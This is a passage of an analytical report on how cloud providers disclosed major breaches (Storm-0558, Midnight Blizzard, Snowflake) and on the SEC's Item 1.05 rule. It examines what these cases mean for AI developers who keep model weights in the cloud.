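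When a provider charges for detailed logs, a customer has to decide whether to buy them before it has any reason to think it needs them, because it can't buy last month's log after learning of an intrusion. The provider selling the logs also runs the systems whose failure would make them necessary. There are reasons to charge, since logs take up a great deal of storage, customers' needs vary, and most customers would never read MailItemsAccessed. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the practice of charging for such logs "should stop." It also asked providers to agree on a free minimum standard covering all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider, which would go further than Microsoft's change. If providers applied this standard to storage, an AI developer could see when a provider's technician, or an intruder using the technician's login, opened the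 volume with its weights.

Microsoft began rolling out the expanded logs in September 2023 and started lengthening the storage period that October. The list of new standard logs it later published includes MailItemsAccessed, the log that Big Yellow Taxi relied on. Premium customers kept some advantages, including a default storage period of one year and the option to extend it to ten. According to CISA, a group of federal agencies tested the expanded logs for six months before all agencies became eligible for them in February 2024, regardless of license.

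### The crash dump that nobody found

Microsoft told customers fairly soon how Storm-0558 had used the key, but not how the group had got it. On September 6, 2023, it published an apparent explanation. Microsoft wrote that the system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program's memory. Crash dumps should leave out secret keys, but a timing error had left the key in this one. Staff had then moved the dump from Microsoft's isolated production network to its internet-connected corporate network for debugging. Storm-0558 had later taken over the account of an engineer with access to the debugging files.

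There was some evidence for the last step, because Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. The board traced that intrusion to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and that Microsoft then gave the engineer Microsoft credentials to use on it. Once inside the network, the group looked for documents about identity systems.

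In its September post, Microsoft acknowledged that no log showed the group copying the key, because it had not kept logs from that time. It called the crash dump "the most probable mechanism." It also said it had finished its technical investigation and fixed the timing error and the scanners that should have spotted the key. The Stack quoted one reader who thought the report had set a new standard for openness about security incidents. In *Storm-0558 Update*, researchers at the security company Wiz applauded Microsoft's openness but felt that the post raised as many questions as it answered.

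Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key and had established only that such a leak was technically possible. The company realized soon after publication that the post was wrong on this point and admitted this to the board in a November 2023 interview, but it did not tell its customers. It told the board that it was considering an update but had not decided. When the board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that explaining how it was weighing a correction would reveal privileged legal advice. On March 5, 2024, it promised an update soon.

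Microsoft published the correction on March 12 as a note at the top of the original post, 188 days after it first appeared and about four months after the admission to the board, which was then finishing its report. Microsoft said it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also changed its explanation of the timing error, saying the error had affected whether a dump could leave the secure network, not whether the key could be in one. Its leading theory was still that mistakes by its staff had let the key out and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account.

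Microsoft had told the board early in the review that it believed the errors were "not material." That position is defensible if a fact is material only when it changes which customers were hit or what they must do next. The correction did not add a victim, lengthen the intrusion, or give customers anything new to do.

The board disagreed, and it had the better argument. It reasoned that losing a key by unknown means is far more serious than losing it in a known way, because the company cannot be sure it has closed the hole. In the winter of 2023, nobody knew how the key had got out, whether the route was still open, or whether other keys had left the same way, a possibility the board considered unresolved. But an AI developer deciding then whether to keep its weights on Microsoft's machines would have read that a freak accident had exposed the key and that Microsoft had since repaired the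 causes. Customers were making decisions about risk based on an account that Microsoft knew was false on the most important question.

The stolen key also shows how hard it can be to trace the theft of a file. Microsoft had strong reason to protect the key and owned all the systems involved. It pursued 46 theories, but by the end of the board's review it still did not know how or when the key was taken. It learned of the theft only because the thief used the key on Microsoft's own service and a customer noticed. Someone who stole model weights could use them without returning to the provider's systems, so the provider might never learn of the theft.

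### The board's recommendations on openness and notice

In a report dated March 20, 2024, and published that April, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Of the report's 25 recommendations, numbers 14 to 19 cover what providers should disclose and how they should reach victims.

| No. | What the board asked for | What had happened in 2023 |
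| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | US cloud providers should report any intrusion into their systems by suspected foreign-government hackers to the US government, even if no rule requires it | Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it had confirmed more details |
| 15 | Providers should tell agencies, customers and others what they know and what they do not know from the start of an investigation | Microsoft's early advice sent British investigators looking for infected devices |
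| 16 | Providers should promptly correct significant errors in what they tell the public or customers | The crash-dump post stood uncorrected for six months |
| 17 | Providers should list all vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalog of software flaws, including those that customers need not fix | The flaw that let a consumer key open business mail was in Microsoft's own systems, so customers had nothing to install |
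| 18 | Providers, the government and makers of phone software should create a distinctive alert for serious cases, like the "Amber Alert" that phones show when a child has been abducted | Some victims took Microsoft's warnings for spam |
| 19 | Providers should identify the most sensitive victims, make sure they have received the notice and advise them on what to do next | Congressman Bacon distrusted the first email and learned of the intrusion from the FBI |

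These would have helped most of the people Storm-0558 spied on, but they would do less for a company that has had a file stolen. An alert on a phone suits a congressman with a personal account better than a developer's security team, and recommendation 14 would send the report to the government, not to the customer. None of the six sets a deadline in hours. The board suggested that federal agencies consider writing the reporting duty into their cloud contracts, but private customers would have to negotiate that term themselves.

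Recommendation 15 is probably the most useful to a developer. If Microsoft had followed it, its September 2023 post would have said that a crash dump was one possible explanation and that nobody had found the dump. Customers could then have drawn their own conclusions. This would also have embarrassed Microsoft somewhat. When a provider expects lawsuits, its lawyers will tell it to say as little as possible, and a recommendation that nobody can enforce does little to change that advice.

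### Microsoft's reply to Congress and the Secure Future Initiative

Although Microsoft had declined on legal grounds to discuss its plans for the correction, the board said the company cooperated fully and answered its questions as well as it could. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security. In his written statement, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, "without equivocation or hesitation." Those issues included the late correction, so Smith was in effect dropping the claim that the errors had not mattered.

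Smith said 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and promised to act on all 16. He said the Amber Alert idea would require government and industry to work together, and he offered Microsoft's help. He also announced that, from July, security work would determine a third of the individual-performance portion of each top executive's bonus. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as accepting blame at some points and deflecting criticism at others. Smith spent much of his statement on the aggression of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. His account of it may be accurate, but it does not explain why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

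Microsoft has pursued these promises mainly through the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program it launched in November 2023, before the board reported. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Much of that work has addressed the faults that Storm-0558 exploited. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* reported that Microsoft had moved all the signing keys for both identity systems into tamper-resistant hardware or specially protected virtual machines and was replacing them automatically. By November 2025, Microsoft was using its standard library to check more than 94% of the business identity tokens that its own services handled. This makes it much less likely that a team will repeat the mail service's mistake by writing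 its own checking code or misunderstanding somebody else's. TechTarget reported that Microsoft has also begun keeping the identity system's security logs for two years.

The program is unfinished. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, of which five were nearly complete. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported 98.7% progress in isolating credentials that an intruder could use to move from one part of the company to another. Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion led to the key in roughly this way.

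Microsoft can point to less progress on notifying customers. Its clearest progress is on recommendation 17. From January to November 2025 it listed 1,096 vulnerabilities in the public catalog, including 53 cloud flaws that required no action from customers, the kind that providers used to fix without telling anyone. It also reported that it had standardized its messages during incidents, which it said made them faster and more open, but it gave no figures. Since 2026 its warnings about government-backed hackers have also appeared inside Microsoft Defender, its security software, where a company's security staff are less likely to mistake them for spam. The change doesn't help someone like Bacon, who has a personal account and no security staff.

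The government has so far mostly offered advice. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes voluntary draft guidance from CISA and NIST, the federal standards agency, on how cloud providers and agencies should protect tokens and keys. Customers could also put pressure on Microsoft by leaving, and the federal government is one of its largest. In *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*, a later statement about a ransomware attack on a hospital chain, Wyden's office complained that Microsoft's security record had not affected its federal contracts, and blamed the company's market dominance and government agencies' inaction.

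## Midnight Blizzard, 2024: stolen customer emails and the new SEC disclosure rule

In late November 2023, while Microsoft was weighing whether to correct its account of the Storm-0558 key, a Russian group broke into the company's systems. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the American and British governments identify it as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group copied email belonging to Microsoft's senior leaders and other staff, and some of that email contained customers' passwords.

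The SEC's new disclosure rule took effect on December 18, 2023, while the group was still in Microsoft's systems. The rule sets a deadline of four business days, which is firmer than any in the standard cloud contracts. But it requires companies to inform investors, so under it customers learn only what companies tell investors.

### What Item 1.05 requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies whose shares or bonds trade on American markets. These companies announce significant events, such as a merger or a new chief executive, on Form 8-K, which the SEC publishes online. In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form. A company must use it to describe a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, as Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains.

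An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The filing deadline runs from the day the company decides that an incident is material, which may be long after it discovers the intrusion. A company that decides on a Thursday has until the following Wednesday. It must decide "without unreasonable delay," which is about as vague as the "undue delay" in cloud contracts. In the filing, the company describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and it must later amend the filing to add important facts it did not yet have.

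The Attorney General can postpone a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can then add another 30 and, in extraordinary national-security cases, 60 more.

The SEC argued that investors needed more timely and consistent information, which laws requiring confidential reports to the government would not provide (quoted in Dark Reading's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements*). A cloud customer can read the provider's public filing, but the rule doesn't require the provider to name the customer, tell it which files the intruder opened or answer its questions.

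A theft may also be material to the customer but not to the provider. Suppose Linden, the fictional AI developer, pays $10 million a year to a listed cloud provider with annual revenue of $100 billion. If an intruder copies Linden's model weights, Linden may lose most of what it owns, while the provider risks losing 0.01% of its revenue. The provider might still find the theft material because of the harm to its reputation, but it could reasonably decide otherwise and file nothing.

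If Linden were a listed company, as Anthropic is preparing to become, it would probably have to file a disclosure. The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so it includes weights on rented machines. The SEC refused to exempt incidents on other companies' systems, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. However, it allowed companies to rely on what they learn through their normal channels with the supplier. Linden would therefore have to describe the theft to investors based on whatever the provider chose to share.

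### From a test account to the executives' mail

According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), the group got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Trying many passwords on one account would usually lock it. The group targeted a limited number of accounts, made few attempts on each and sent its traffic through home internet connections around the world, so the attempts looked like those of ordinary users. One attempt succeeded. The account was in an old test tenant (one organization's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) and did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

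Through the test account, the group found an old test application with high-level access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Such applications use OAuth, a standard that lets a program access data with permissions someone has granted it, without that person's password. The group created several applications of its own and a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them. It then used the old test application to give its new applications a role called full_access_as_app, which allows a program to open mailboxes. These applications signed in to Microsoft's mail service and copied messages without needing an executive's password.

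On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected the intrusion in its logs of Exchange Web Services, which programs use to read mail. By about January 13, it had shut Midnight Blizzard out of the mailboxes. The group seems to have first looked for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

Microsoft said that if staff had set up the test tenant in 2024, its policies would have required the tenant to ask for a second proof of identity. The tenant predated those policies, and nobody had updated or removed it. A customer reading an assurance report on Azure would have been unlikely to learn of it, since the tenant was not part of a service that Microsoft sold.

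### What Microsoft disclosed in January and March

Microsoft filed its 8-K on Friday, January 19. Because that Monday was a public holiday, this was the fourth business day after it detected the intrusion, so Microsoft would have met the deadline even if the clock had started at detection. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) reported that a group associated with a foreign state had taken information from "a very small percentage" of employees' email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. It also reported that the incident had not had a material impact on the company's operations, and that the company had not decided whether a material effect on its finances was likely, so the rule, read literally, did not yet require Microsoft to file.

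The same day, Microsoft (2024) published a blog post saying there was no evidence that the group had any access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems." This assurance is not in the Item 1.05 text. Microsoft attached the post to its 8-K as an exhibit that it "furnished" but did not "file," which under securities law spares a company one kind of liability for misleading statements. General anti-fraud law still applies to the post, but it protects people who trade Microsoft's securities, not its cloud customers.

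On March 8, seven weeks later, Microsoft amended the filing. It disclosed in its *Form 8-K/A* (2024) that the group had used information from the stolen email to get into, or try to get into, some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems, and that the attack was still going on. In a blog post, Microsoft (2024) added that the group was trying to use passwords, keys and other "secrets" from the stolen mail, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft by email. Some of the group's activity, including password spraying, had increased as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft still had not determined that the incident was likely to affect its finances materially.

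The January assurance may have been accurate when Microsoft gave it, because the March post describes source code access that the company had seen "in recent weeks." But it was a poor basis for a customer's decisions, because the group already had the email in January and Microsoft did not yet know what the group could do with it.

The March assurance was also narrower. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its "customer-facing systems" had been compromised, but it did not repeat its earlier claim about AI systems. The omission may mean nothing, since many of Microsoft's AI systems are customer-facing. But a developer with weights on Azure could not tell from the public statements whether the earlier assurance still held. Microsoft also did not explain which logs it had searched or how far back they went, so readers could not judge how reliable its finding of "no evidence" was.

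### Why stolen email put customers at risk

An engineer who cannot connect a program to a cloud storage account might email the full connection settings, including the key, to a support contact at the provider. That key is often enough to read everything in the account. Customers can also create a web link that opens a particular file for anyone who has it, until an expiry date they choose. If a developer emailed Microsoft such a link to a file of model weights, valid for a year, an intruder who read the email eight months later could download the weights.

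An intrusion of this kind is hard to classify as the provider's or the customer's, because the intruder gets the key from the provider's mailbox and then uses it on the customer's account, where the download looks legitimate. Unless the provider tells the customer about the stolen email, the customer will probably blame only its own engineer's carelessness with the key, not knowing that the thief got it from the provider.

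Microsoft's contract may not have required it to warn all of these customers, because an email to an account manager is not obviously "Customer Data". The contract's promise of notice does cover data that customers supply to get technical support or consulting, which would include some of the stolen mail. In the notices it sent that June, Microsoft said it was sharing the emails as part of its "commitment to transparency," according to CRN's *Microsoft Expands Notices To Customers Over Russia-Linked Email Hack*.

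### Emergency Directive 24-02

The federal government was among the customers whose mail the group had taken. On April 2, 2024, CISA issued *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive that civilian federal agencies must obey, and made it public on April 11. In it, CISA called the theft of correspondence between agencies and Microsoft a "grave and unacceptable risk." By then Microsoft and CISA had notified every agency whose correspondence Microsoft had identified as stolen.

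Microsoft agreed to give agencies the metadata (normally details such as sender, recipient and date) for any of their stolen emails that contained passwords or other credentials. For the rest of the federal correspondence, it would provide metadata on request to the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, an FBI-led group of agencies that had volunteered to be the government's single point of contact.

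An agency that learned of an exposed credential had to deal with it immediately. By April 30 it also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, shut down applications it no longer used, and search its logs for suspicious logins under the exposed accounts. Every affected agency, even one with no known exposed credential, had until the same date to identify the full content of its correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and assess the damage. Agencies had to send CISA status reports by April 8 and May 1, then weekly updates if they were still replacing exposed credentials.

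These requirements were much stronger than any a private customer could impose on itself or on Microsoft, but CISA still relied on Microsoft at each step. Microsoft identified which mailboxes the group had opened, which messages it had taken and which of those contained secrets. If Microsoft overlooked a message, the affected agency would have had no metadata for it. An agency could search its own mail for secrets Microsoft had missed, but it needed to know which Microsoft accounts to search for. CISA offered to help read and analyze the messages, but it could not order Microsoft to hand over its logs, because an emergency directive binds agencies and not their suppliers.

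On the day of publication, Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA knew of no agency "production environments" (systems that run real work rather than tests) compromised through exposed credentials, TechTarget reported. The Department of Veterans Affairs later said that intruders had used one stolen credential in January to enter a test environment for about a second, apparently to see whether it worked. That is long enough to start copying a file. Microsoft notified the department in March.

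### Notices that looked like phishing

CISA's requirements applied only to civilian federal agencies, but in announcing the directive it said other organizations might also be affected and encouraged them to contact their Microsoft account team. State and local governments got a special email address for help. A private company that had heard nothing had to ask its account team, which could tell it only what Microsoft had found so far.

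In late June, more than five months after detecting the intrusion, Microsoft sent another round of notices. Neowin's *Microsoft reveals even more emails to customers were accessed by Russia-based hackers* reprints a Microsoft statement that some notices gave more detail to customers it had already warned, while others went to customers it had not notified before. Microsoft told recipients that Midnight Blizzard had read emails between Microsoft and their organization. The notices included a link where recipients could name someone to read the stolen messages in a secure system built for the purpose.

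The email content was more useful than anything Microsoft had offered Storm-0558's victims, because customers could read the messages and look for keys in them without relying on Microsoft's description. In April, Microsoft had promised federal agencies only metadata.

Microsoft's notice resembled a phishing attack because it was an unexpected email asking administrators to follow a link and nominate a colleague for access to sensitive data. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that some recipients asked on Reddit whether it was one. BornCity's *Midnight Blizzard hack* described notices that landed in spam folders and quoted an administrator who complained that the linked site lacked the kind of security certificate that Microsoft's other sites use. Customers went to forums or called Microsoft's support line to find out if the notice was real. Less than three months earlier, the Cyber Safety Review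 Board had recommended a distinctive, recognizable alert.

Journalists gradually identified some of the recipients, including the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Peace Corps, and more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities. The Peace Corps told Fortune (2024) that the notice had allowed its staff to fix the problem. Microsoft has not published a full list or said how many customers' emails the group took.

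| Date in 2024 | Who learned something | What they learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 19 | Investors and the public | The group had taken employees' email; Microsoft had no evidence that it reached customer environments, source code or AI systems |
| By January 25 | Some other organizations | Midnight Blizzard was targeting them too |
| By March 8 | Customers whose secrets Microsoft had found so far | Their passwords or keys were in the stolen mail |
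| March 8 | Investors and the public | The group had reached source code and internal systems, and was trying to use customers' secrets |
| April 2 | Civilian federal agencies | What they had to check and replace by April 30 |
| April 11 | The public | The group had taken federal agencies' correspondence |
| Late June | More customers, some for the first time | The group had read their emails, which they could now inspect |

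Microsoft could have reduced the delay by warning every customer in January, before it had finished reading the stolen mail, to replace any password or key they had ever emailed to the company. Many customers would have changed keys unnecessarily and some would have panicked, but changing a key usually takes minutes, and the group spent February using the keys it had stolen.

### The SEC staff's advice and how companies file now

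Other technology companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. The server and cloud company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) disclosed in January 2024 that Midnight Blizzard had broken into its cloud-based email, as iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft* reported. HPE had learned of the intrusion on December 12, more than five weeks earlier. That May, the file-storage company Dropbox reported a break-in at its electronic-signature service, a week after discovering it. The intruder had accessed customers' hashed (scrambled) passwords and keys that connected the service to customers' other software. Dropbox said it did not expect a material effect on its business as a whole.

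The law firm Debevoise (2024) found a similar tendency in the first hundred days of the rule. Eleven companies had filed, and most disclosed incidents before they could finish analyzing the financial effects. The early notice was welcome for customers, but it was confusing for investors to read under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" that an incident might not be material.

On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, published advice that Item 1.05 was only for incidents a company had found to be material. For other incidents, or where the company had not yet decided, he encouraged it to use another part of the form, such as Item 8.01, which companies may use for anything they think investors should know. If the company later found the incident material, it would have four business days from then to file under Item 1.05. Gerding also reminded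 companies to consider more than the financial cost, including harm to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness (Debevoise, 2025).

Companies followed the advice. Debevoise counted 17 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 before the advice and nine more by the end of 2024. According to ComplianceHub (2026), Debevoise's tracker showed 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by May 2026, and most of the incidents that companies first reported voluntarily never led to a finding of materiality. If Microsoft had followed this advice in January 2024, it would have filed under Item 8.01 or not filed at all.

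Observers disagree about how much detail the filings contain. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave minimal detail. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found more information about affected systems and stolen data in recent filings, especially those under Item 1.05. Both can be right, since the early filings had so little detail that later ones could improve and still be sparse.

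A filing by F5, which makes equipment and software that large organizations use to manage network traffic, shows how the national-security delay can work. F5 learned on August 9, 2025 that a foreign government's hackers had had long-term access to its systems and had taken source code, information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed, and technical details about some customers' installations. The Justice Department decided on September 12 that a delay was warranted, and F5 filed on October 15, when it also released fixes. AT&T had received a similar delay in 2024. The delay gave F5 time to prepare the fixes before other attackers knew to look for the flaws. But for more than two months, most of F5's customers did not know that hackers had information about unfixed flaws in equipment they relied on.

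### The SolarWinds lawsuit

The SEC's best-known cybersecurity disclosure case concerned the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, carried out by the same Russian group. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security before the attack and playing down the damage afterward. The suit relied on older anti-fraud and record-keeping laws because the events predated Item 1.05.

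In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about what the company told investors after the attack. He allowed the SEC to proceed with claims that a security statement on the company's website was false. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025, ending the case without a trial or a penalty.

Between those two events, in October 2024, the SEC settled with four companies that the SolarWinds hackers had broken into: Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast. They paid nearly $7 million in total over claims that they had minimized the intrusions. Mimecast's case is the closest to Microsoft's because Mimecast sells cloud-based email security. The SEC faulted it for not telling investors what kind of code the hackers had taken or how many encrypted customer credentials they had accessed. Two of the SEC's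 five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected, arguing that the agency should treat hacked companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one."

Their view has since gained support at the SEC, where a new chairman, Paul Atkins, took over in 2025 and set out to cut disclosure requirements. A cloud provider deciding how candid to be in an 8-K now has less reason to fear the SEC than it did in 2024, though its shareholders can still sue. A customer that relied on the 8-K when deciding where to keep its weights would have to seek a remedy under its contract or general laws against deception.

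### Does early disclosure help attackers?

Banking associations have led the campaign against Item 1.05. In May 2025 they petitioned the SEC to repeal it. According to LexBlog, their complaints included interference with law enforcement and confusion among investors. They repeated the request the following April in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from the securities industry's trade association and four other groups.

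Their main security argument is that a company may have to publish while it is still removing an intruder, which alerts the intruder and shows other criminals that the company is vulnerable. Government agencies then have less time to warn other likely targets quietly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* reports that a coalition of security companies raised the same concern about uncontained incidents. SIFMA adds that the delay procedure is too cumbersome to help, because a company must give the FBI or another agency detailed information when it knows least about the incident.

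The associations also say that criminals use the rule for extortion by threatening to report victims to the SEC. In November 2023, before companies had to comply with the rule, one ransomware gang announced that it had filed an SEC complaint against MeridianLink, a software company it had hacked.

The Microsoft case gives the timing argument little support. Microsoft had removed the group from the mailboxes by about January 13, so the group already knew it had been caught when the 8-K came out six days later. Its later attacks used passwords it already had, which it would still have had if Microsoft had stayed silent. Disclosure also let customers and government agencies learn of the theft within a week and start asking Microsoft whether their own messages were involved, a benefit the SEC did not design the rule to provide. They might otherwise have waited for Microsoft to finish reviewing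 the stolen mail, which took until at least June.

F5's case is better evidence for the associations. An announcement in August 2025 would have alerted every attacker to unfixed flaws before customers had any fixes to install. But F5 obtained a delay, so its case is also evidence that the exception can work for a company with good lawyers and a serious national-security problem. A smaller company with an ordinary criminal inside its network might not get a delay.

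These arguments concern public announcements and are much weaker against private notice to a customer. If an intruder copies Linden's weights, the provider can tell Linden in confidence. Some lawyers worried that the SEC's ban on selectively disclosing important information to favored investors would prevent this. In June 2024 Gerding clarified that Item 1.05 does not stop companies from discussing an incident privately with customers or suppliers, and that they can generally avoid breaching the ban by using a confidentiality agreement. A provider that refuses to tell a customer about a theft therefore cannot easily blame securities law.

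SIFMA and its allies also suggested changes in case the SEC keeps its cybersecurity rules, and two of them would matter to a listed AI developer. The first would limit the definition of "information systems" to systems within the company's control, which might exclude weights on a cloud provider's machines. The second would count only incidents that materially disrupt or degrade a company's operations. That test comes from banking regulation, and it suits banks because their regulators worry most about payments stopping. But copying a file doesn't disrupt operations, so a developer might not have to report the theft of its best model's weights, even though they are its main asset.

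Item 1.05 remained in force in early December 2026, and the SEC appears not to have proposed repealing it, though it has proposed cutting other disclosure requirements. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) describes proposals to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and to rescind the climate disclosure rules. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) describes a November proposal to shorten disclosures on executive pay. If the SEC repeals Item 1.05, companies could still report incidents under Item 8.01, as most already do, but that item is voluntary and has no deadline.

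## Snowflake in 2024 and Oracle in 2025: disputes over whose breach it was

Microsoft admitted that Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard had broken into its own systems. Snowflake in 2024 and Oracle in 2025 denied that anyone had breached their clouds, while criminals offered their customers' data for sale. Whose breach it was can determine whether the provider must notify customers at all, because AWS and Google, for example, promise notice only when their own security has failed.

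### Old passwords and 165 warnings

Snowflake rents out databases in which companies store and analyze large amounts of information, such as sales records. In early 2024, a customer's employees could usually log in from anywhere on the internet with a username and password.

An extortion group that the security company Mandiant calls UNC5537 stole the data using passwords collected by infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. Criminals trade these logins. Some of the infections dated from 2020, and many were on personal computers. They tried the passwords on Snowflake, and if an account required only a password, the group could copy any data that user could read.

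Requiring a second proof of identity at login (a second factor) would have stopped most of the Snowflake breach, as would changing the password or allowing connections only from the customer's own network. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024), the affected accounts had neither a required second factor nor a list of permitted networks, and in many cases nobody had changed the password for as long as four years.

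CyberScoop reported that Mandiant dated the group's first activity to April 14, 2024, and that on April 19 it began investigating data stolen from a database it could not yet identify. Snowflake said it became aware of the campaign on May 23, more than five weeks after the first activity. By June 10, Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organizations that they might be exposed.

Thieves stole the call and text records of roughly 110 million AT&T customers, nearly all the company had, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The records covered about six months and showed who had contacted whom, and some identified the cell tower used, but they didn't include names or the content of messages. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that thieves took 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster, with order and contact details.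 The bank Santander lost information about its employees and about customers in Spain, Chile and Uruguay.

### Snowflake's defense and its default settings

In a joint statement on June 2, 2024, Snowflake and the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike said they had found no evidence that a flaw, misconfiguration or breach of Snowflake's platform had caused the thefts, or that the thieves had used a Snowflake employee's login to carry them out. An intruder had entered a former employee's demo accounts, which also lacked multi-factor authentication, but Snowflake said these held nothing sensitive and did not connect to its production or corporate systems. In July it announced that both firms had finished investigating and stood by the June statement.

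The evidence for Snowflake's version of events is good. Mandiant traced the intrusion to stolen credentials at every victim that had engaged it directly. Mandiant and Snowflake also established that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had logins that had leaked before. Up to about a fifth had no known leak, but investigators don't see every list of stolen logins that criminals trade. Mandiant belongs to Google, which sells a rival database service, so it had little commercial reason to protect Snowflake.

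Critics mostly accept that the thieves used customers' passwords but still blame Snowflake. The *Smith v Ticketmaster complaint* (2024), from one of the consumer lawsuits, argues that Snowflake could easily have required a second login factor but left it off by default. In a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2024), senators told Snowflake that the AT&T and Ticketmaster thefts appeared to have been "easily preventable."

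The critics' best evidence is that Snowflake did not announce a way for administrators to require a second factor from every user in an account until July 9, 2024. Before that, users had to enroll themselves, and a customer that wanted to require a second factor had to do it another way, such as by sending all logins through its own identity system. Snowflake can fairly reply that AT&T has plenty of security staff who could have done this. But a provider that knows most customers keep the default settings is making a security decision for them when it chooses those defaults.

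The customers also chose their words carefully. Good Morning America quoted AT&T as saying the incident was "limited to an AT&T workspace on Snowflake's cloud platform" and had not affected AT&T's network. Ticketmaster told the SEC about activity in "a third-party cloud database environment," according to TechRadar's *Snowflake says it wasn't to blame for Ticketmaster breach*. Snowflake said its platform was intact, so AT&T's and Snowflake's statements together implied that thieves had taken 110 million people's phone records without breaching AT&T's network or Snowflake's platform.

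### AT&T's twelve-week delay

AT&T learned on April 19, 2024, that somebody claimed to have copied its call logs, and the copying continued until April 25. The Justice Department decided on May 9, and again on June 5, that the SEC's rule justified a delay in telling investors about the theft, according to AT&T's Form 8-K on Board Cybersecurity (2024). AT&T filed the form on July 12, twelve weeks after it first heard of the theft, and said it would notify the affected customers.

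The company cited national security and public safety. Call records can reveal whom an official or informant talks to and roughly where, and the government presumably wanted to limit the damage before more people looked for the data. But meanwhile the people in the records could do nothing to protect themselves, and the senators' letter mentioned stalkers among those who might use such data.

AT&T's silence may also have harmed other Snowflake customers. AT&T knew its records had been stolen more than a month before Snowflake says it learned of the campaign. If AT&T had worked out by then where the records came from, warning Snowflake might have protected some of those customers. Breach clauses require providers to warn customers, but a customer may discover a breach before its provider does.

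### Snowflake's new login rules and the lawsuits

Since October 2024, Snowflake has required a second factor by default from human users of newly created accounts. For existing accounts, Snowflake promised in December 2024 to block password-only logins by November 2025, then moved the last deadline to October 2026, two and a half years after the thefts. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes the change to customers' complaints that the original schedule was too complex. Trial accounts are exempt, as are "reader" accounts, which customers create to share data with outsiders.

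Programs were among the harder cases because a program cannot answer a prompt on a phone. Customers had to find every automated connection that used a password and rebuild it to use something safer, such as a cryptographic key. Keboola, whose data service relies on Snowflake, warned users in *Action Required* that older connections would stop working once its own rollout began on September 7, 2026. Changing such a default overnight would break customers' software, so providers have a good reason to choose a safe default at the start.

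Consumers sued both Snowflake and its customers. In October 2024 a panel of judges sent the federal cases to Judge Brian Morris in Montana. The plaintiffs allege that more than 500 million people were affected, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's page for *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. They argue that Snowflake's "shared responsibility" model makes it jointly responsible for protecting the data, though providers normally use that phrase to explain which duties belong to the customer.

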